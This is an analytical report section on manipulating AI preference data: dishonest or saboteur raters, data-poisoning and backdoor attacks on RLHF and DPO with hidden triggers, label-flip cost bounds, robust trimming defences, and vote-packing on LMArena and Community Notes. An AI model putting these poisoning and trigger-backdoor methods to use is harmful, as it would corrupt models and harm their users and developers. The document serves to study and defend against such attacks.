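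Suppose 80% of raters prefer A. People often treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so the two groups make different predictions:

| | Actual share | Majority's prediction | Minority's prediction | Average prediction | Answer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 70% | 86% | −0.07 |
| B | 20% | 10% | 30% | 12% | +0.47 |

The minority scores well because its answer is more common than people predicted. Raters who prefer A expect only 10% to choose B, so they do not expect to gain by claiming to prefer B. Prelec proved that, in a large population, honesty is each rater's best response when everyone else is honest. The proof holds only if raters start with the same beliefs about the population and update those beliefs based on their own opinions.

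This answers the objection that accuracy scoring needs a right answer, but its guarantee is weaker than strategyproofness because it holds only if the other raters are honest. B's supporters could agree to predict that almost nobody will choose B, which would lower their prediction scores but raise one another's scores for choosing it. The incentive to be honest also disappears when raters already know how opinion is split. If everyone correctly predicts an 80/20 split, both answers score zero, and raters who prefer B have no financial reason to say so.

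Hao and Duan note that existing peer-prediction schemes are designed for one-off decisions and lack their own method's guarantee of learning over time. Developers would also need to use the scores to set pay, not voting weight, because weighting votes by score would give extra influence to whichever opinion people underestimate. Even then, a rater who cares more about the model's answers than about the fee could accept a lower score to change them.

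## What if raters mean harm, or someone packs the rater pool?

Payments and track records can discourage lying by raters who want money, influence or answers that suit them, but a saboteur may accept a fine or a lower weight to spoil a model. Strategyproofness doesn't stop saboteurs either, because it removes only the gain from misreporting. Someone can also steer a model without falsifying any labels, by filling the pool with like-minded raters or by deciding whose labels count.

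### What corrupted labels have done to models

Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, summarise RankPoison, a 2024 attack in which a malicious rater reversed a fairly small number of preferences and the trained model wrote noticeably longer answers. In one version, the model did this only when the prompt began with a particular word, which would make the change easy to miss in routine testing.

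PoisonBench, a benchmark from the same year, tested many models against two kinds of attack. One made a model worse in some respect, such as helpfulness, when a chosen trigger was present. The other made it mention a chosen brand or politician. The effect grew with the logarithm of the poisoned share, so going from 1% to 2% would add about as much as going from 2% to 4%. Models often responded to variations of the trigger that had never appeared in training, so testing for one suspicious phrase could miss the problem.

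Corruption can also spread through labels that a model produces. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained a small model on human labels, then used it to label the data for a larger one. As the share of deliberately harmful human labels rose from 5% to 20%, the larger model behaved more harmfully. Giving more weight to the small model's confident labels reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Ding and colleagues' method also uses a model to label most comparisons, so it could pass on errors in the same way.

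The damage may fall on one group of users. Abbas and colleagues added toxic answers to prompts in African American Vernacular English to an otherwise clean training set. They gave the trained Llama models equivalent prompts in that dialect and in standard American English. With 1% of the data poisoned, a 1-billion-parameter model became markedly more toxic in reply to the dialect, while its replies to standard English changed little. They poisoned example answers, not preference labels, so the result is only indirect evidence about raters. It is still a good reason to test a model separately for each group, because an average over all users could hide the harm.

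### Why some attacks need far fewer labels than others

These results seem to conflict with a 2025 proof by Nika and colleagues. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), the proof shows that an attacker who can only add comparisons must add a number proportional to the size of the original dataset. Much of the difference comes from how many honest labels the attacker must outweigh.

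Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons between a neutral answer and one that promotes a product, and 500 of them concern one topic. Honest raters choose the neutral answer 80% of the time. If the reward model can score that topic separately from the rest, the attacker needs the following numbers of labels to put the promotional answer ahead:

| Attacker's aim | Honest labels for the neutral answer | Labels to reverse | Share of the dataset reversed | Labels to add instead |
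|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote a product on one topic | 400 | 151 | 0.15% | 301 |
| Promote products on every topic | 80,000 | 30,001 | 30% | 60,001 |

Reversing an honest label has twice the effect of adding a false one, because it also removes the honest label. If the attacker uses a trigger phrase that never appears in the honest data, no honest labels counteract the false ones, so a small number of false labels may be enough however large the dataset is.

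Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound for DPO when the policy is log-linear, meaning that fixed features and their weights determine each response's probability. Reversing a label then shifts the gradient of the loss by a fixed amount, whatever the current policy. The gradient at the attacker's target policy, g, measures how strongly the clean data pull training away from that target. To cancel this pull, the attacker needs at least

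‖g‖ / (2β)

reversed labels, where 2β is the most that one reversal can shift the gradient. The loss adds up over all comparisons, so for a fixed target g normally grows in proportion to the dataset. The attacker must then corrupt a roughly constant share of it, as in the second row of the table. Some targets are out of reach even if the attacker may reverse any number of labels, and deciding whether a target is reachable is computationally hard in general.

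*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that the most realistic attacker is a rater who can change labels but not prompts or responses. It also shows how to carry out existing attacks with fewer changed labels, so the numbers reported for those attacks may overstate the effort required.

People who supply the material to be compared can also manipulate a model. *DPOison-VL* (2026) tested attacks on four models that process both images and text. Changes to the images too small for people to notice steered the models, even though every preference label was still reasonable. Small amounts of poisoned data were enough, and checking the labels would not have exposed them.

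*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that a system trained on automatically checked answers, such as programs that must pass a test, uses no outside preference labels. Raters therefore cannot corrupt its training, although untrusted computers that generate the responses could still poison it. But automatic tests cannot settle most of the questions on which groups disagree.

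### Training that allows for some bad labels

Defences with a mathematical guarantee usually assume a limit on how much of the data is corrupted. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who sees the whole dataset and can rewrite any share of it up to ε, which must be below one half. Developers know this limit but not which records are false.

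One remedy is trimmed maximum likelihood, which leaves out the share ε of comparisons that fit the reward model worst and trains it on the rest. The remaining error grows almost in proportion to ε if the data cover every relevant kind of response, but the guarantee is weaker if they cover little beyond the best policy. Nika and colleagues report that Mandal and colleagues, working on ordinary RLHF, first obtained an error proportional to ε^(1/4), then improved it to √ε with a different algorithm. When ε is 1%, ε^(1/4) is about 0.32 and √ε is 0.1. These figures leave out constants, so they show how the error grows with corruption, not how large it is. Collecting more data doesn't remove this part of the error if the corrupted share stays the same.

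*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) instead assumes that an attacker reversed at most K labels. It scores each comparison by how far reversing its label would shift the gradient, which depends on how much the two responses' features differ. Its Trim-K method removes the K comparisons with the highest scores, and a softer version gives them less weight. The score is the same whichever response the rater chose, so neither method identifies which labels are false.

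There is a proven limit on how far training under attack can differ from DPO on the full clean data, whichever K labels the attacker reversed. The limit is the sum of the error from discarding honest comparisons and the error from false labels that remain. It applies to log-linear policies whose training stays within a bounded region.

The guarantee does not show that trimming is better than doing nothing. Suppose all 100,000 comparisons have the same score s and K is 1,000. Ordinary DPO's average gradient can shift by at most 0.01s, while the simple formula for Trim-K allows 0.03s. That formula never gives a smaller limit than the corresponding one for ordinary DPO. Trim-K can still do better if the discarded comparisons would have pulled training in much the same direction as the rest, because discarding them then causes little error. In experiments on three preference datasets, Yang and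 colleagues found that trimming helped most when the false labels were concentrated among the high-scoring comparisons. The softer version kept more of the information in the honest labels.

### Can a filter tell a saboteur from a minority?

Suppose all raters are honest, and 80% choose A over B while 20% choose B. The choices of B fit a single reward model worst, so trimmed maximum likelihood removes all of them if developers allow for 20% corruption. The raters then appear unanimous. The method's guarantee still holds, because it assumes that all honest labels come from one set of preferences.

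Nika and colleagues avoid this by fitting a separate reward function to each participant. Their participants each control their own actions in a shared environment, so they don't need one policy for everybody. Developers could likewise trim within each group, but a small group is easier to corrupt. If a minority supplies 500 of 10,000 comparisons, an attacker who corrupts 100 of them changes 1% of the dataset but 20% of the minority's data.

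Trim-K removes comparisons between very different responses, though it does not single out unpopular choices. Zhang and colleagues found that models learned contrasting values much better from deliberately varied responses than from similar ones, so Trim-K could remove the best evidence of what a minority wants.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how well common filters separate careless raters from honest dissenters. They needed datasets that still included the spammers, and only two of 22 candidates were suitable. In one, 123 people had labelled 350 items for harmful language, and other checks had marked 19 of those people as spammers. In the other, 207 online workers had answered 16 questions about their work, and 40 were marked as spammers.

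The researchers ranked raters using three standard measures of reliability and removed those at the bottom. For the online workers, no measure classified raters more accurately than assuming that everyone was genuine, which was correct for 81% of them. For the harmful-language data, two of the measures were more accurate than that assumption when the researchers removed a few raters. The best results came from removing only 2% to 4% of raters, although 15% were spammers. Larger cuts often removed genuine raters who disagreed with the rest, and eventually moved the average label away from the genuine raters' average.

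The measures failed partly because they treat unusual or erratic answers as a sign of spam. Most of the real spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Fleisig and colleagues recommend also using evidence such as the time a rater spends on each item and test questions with known answers. A deliberate saboteur would probably be harder to catch, since they could take their time and pass the tests. Asking for the same label twice, which Saravanan and colleagues use to measure stable disagreement, would not expose a saboteur who lies consistently.

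Filters can work better if developers know which group each rater belongs to. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method that estimates a separate answer for each group while judging how reliable each rater is. In simulations, the method recovered most of the minority's true labels even though the minority had a quarter as much data as the majority. Its accuracy for the minority fell by 4.22% on average as spam rose from 0% to 25%. Some items had too few minority raters for the method to distinguish a real difference of opinion from spam.

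Other developers may want to remove minority opinions. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), which adapts DPO for image generators, aims to correct the "negative influence of minority preferences". This may suit a product designed for majority taste, but cleaning the data this way before max-min training would defeat the purpose of that training.

### Packing a public vote

The best evidence on manipulating a large open pool comes from rankings of language models. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, asks visitors to choose between answers from two anonymous models. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, simulated attacks on about 100,000 of its published votes, covering 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 strategic votes raised some models by as many as 20 places. Gains of two or three places often took fewer than 2,000 votes. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to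 the number of genuine votes, so a larger pool is harder to manipulate, though it can still be done.

The site ranks models by Bradley–Terry scores, so burying rivals works here as it did under Borda, and votes on pairs that don't include the favoured model can still raise it. Attackers could even use honest votes to raise a model by up to 15 places, by asking questions in a language it handled unusually well. Adding copies of other models to the ranking also moved a model by up to 15 places, and both methods together moved one by up to 45.

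Fleisig and colleagues did not try this on the live site, and their results for false votes assume that voters can tell which models they are judging. But developers who train on users' clicks would face a similar problem, because those users also choose the questions and how often to vote. Possible defences include verifying accounts and balancing votes across prompt types. They also tested a ranking method that gives more weight to wins by strong models. With this method, the largest gain from adding copies fell from 15 places to 8, though the average possible gain rose slightly.

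Unequal workloads can give a few raters great influence even without fake accounts. An average rater supplied 0.9% of the labels in the Anthropic dataset described earlier and 0.03% in Community Alignment. If 95 raters label 67 pairs each and another five label 1,000 each, those five supply 44% of the data. Developers could give each rater the same total weight, but then anyone who opens extra accounts gains influence.

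### Fake agreement between opposing sides

No published study seems to have attacked a method that trains a language model on several groups' preferences. The nearest evidence concerns Community Notes, the system through which users of X (formerly Twitter) add corrections to misleading posts. It publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful, which is similar in spirit to protecting the worst-off group. The algorithm predicts each rating as

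average rating + rater's leniency + note's score + rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint.

If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for most of the support and the note's own score stays low. A note needs a score of about 0.40 to be published.

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, showed that coordinated accounts could fake this agreement. The algorithm works out each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, so an attacker can prepare accounts that appear to hold opposing views and then have them support the same note. The researchers calculated from real data that up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores could reach the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. The figure falls to 7.0% if the accounts can take only the range of viewpoints that simulated accounts reached. No note that had already scored low enough to count as unhelpful could reach the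 threshold this way.

They put the cost at about $30 per note, mostly for the phone plans needed to verify accounts. The calculation covers only the core algorithm, not X's other safeguards, such as looking for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes and checking whether a note's score depends on the most active 0.1% of raters. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes, so they know these defences well but also have an interest in how the system appears.

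Broader manipulation again takes more effort. In simulations for *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), coordinated raters had to make up about 20% of the pool to suppress every helpful note with a particular leaning, and notes with other leanings were unaffected.

X has since added a check that recalculates each score using only ratings it requested from contributors. If the two scores differ too much, X does not publish the note. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if the system sampled 1% of raters, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost of an attack from about $30 to $3,000. Developers who train a model can apply this idea more fully by assigning comparisons at random, so raters never choose what to label.

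### Inventing or infiltrating a group

Max-min training has a weakness that Community Notes does not, because a group's size has no effect on the resulting policy. In the earlier 95/5 example, honest reports give both groups a utility of about 0.733. Suppose some fake raters register as a third group and claim that a harmful response, H, is worth 1 to them and that A and B are worth 0. Both honest groups value H at 0. Without a drift penalty, the max-min policy now produces H 42% of the time, and each honest group's utility falls to 0.42, even if the new group has only one member. Under a population-weighted average with reports limited to the range from 0 to 1, adding five fake raters to the original hundred would not change the policy.

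Attackers could also join a real group. If five fake raters join the minority's five members and report 0 for A and 0.9 for B, the group's average value for A falls from 0.65 to 0.325. The policy then gives A 39% of the time instead of 67%. Clustering raters by their choices removes the need to trust what people say about themselves, but brings back the problem Selvam and colleagues found, because fake raters can choose their labels to land in a particular cluster or form a new one.

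*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests modelling differences between raters as a defence, so that attackers cannot exploit the average. The example above shows that this can backfire if every distinct set of preferences is protected. Developers could fix the list of groups in advance, set a minimum group size and verify membership, though strict checks would also exclude some genuine members. They could also rule out clearly harmful responses before combining preferences.

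### Who decides whom to count?

Developers have more power over the rater pool than any outsider. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) identifies three decisions that developers can use to get the result they want: whose values count, how to measure those values and how to combine them. The analysis is conceptual and draws on the history of elections, including voter suppression and gerrymandering. The examples in this report show that similar tactics would work on preference data.

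In the earlier 60/40 example, RLHF favours B. If developers recruited 70 raters of the first type and 30 of the second, A would get 140 points and B 130, so RLHF would favour A without anyone giving a false label. Changing how raters are grouped can be just as effective. In the 95/5 example, when the two groups have equal weight, the policy that maximises the average always gives B. If developers split the majority into two groups, by age for instance, and give all three groups equal weight, A averages 0.75 and B 0.70, so the policy always gives A. Splitting the majority doesn't affect max-min, because both halves want the same thing, but merging the minority into a larger group would remove the minority's protection.

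Whoever measures preferences can also skew the results more subtly, through loaded questions or a narrow choice of answers. Developers who use personas also decide how many of each kind to create. Baum raises a related worry that if AI systems one day count as members of society in their own right, whoever controls one could copy it until it dominated the vote.

Some of these choices have respectable reasons, and Baum's definition of manipulation includes campaigns to give more people a vote. He argues that society's combined values cannot supply the standard for telling good manipulation from bad, because those values depend on who was counted. For the same reason, a vote among the raters cannot settle whether the right people were asked.
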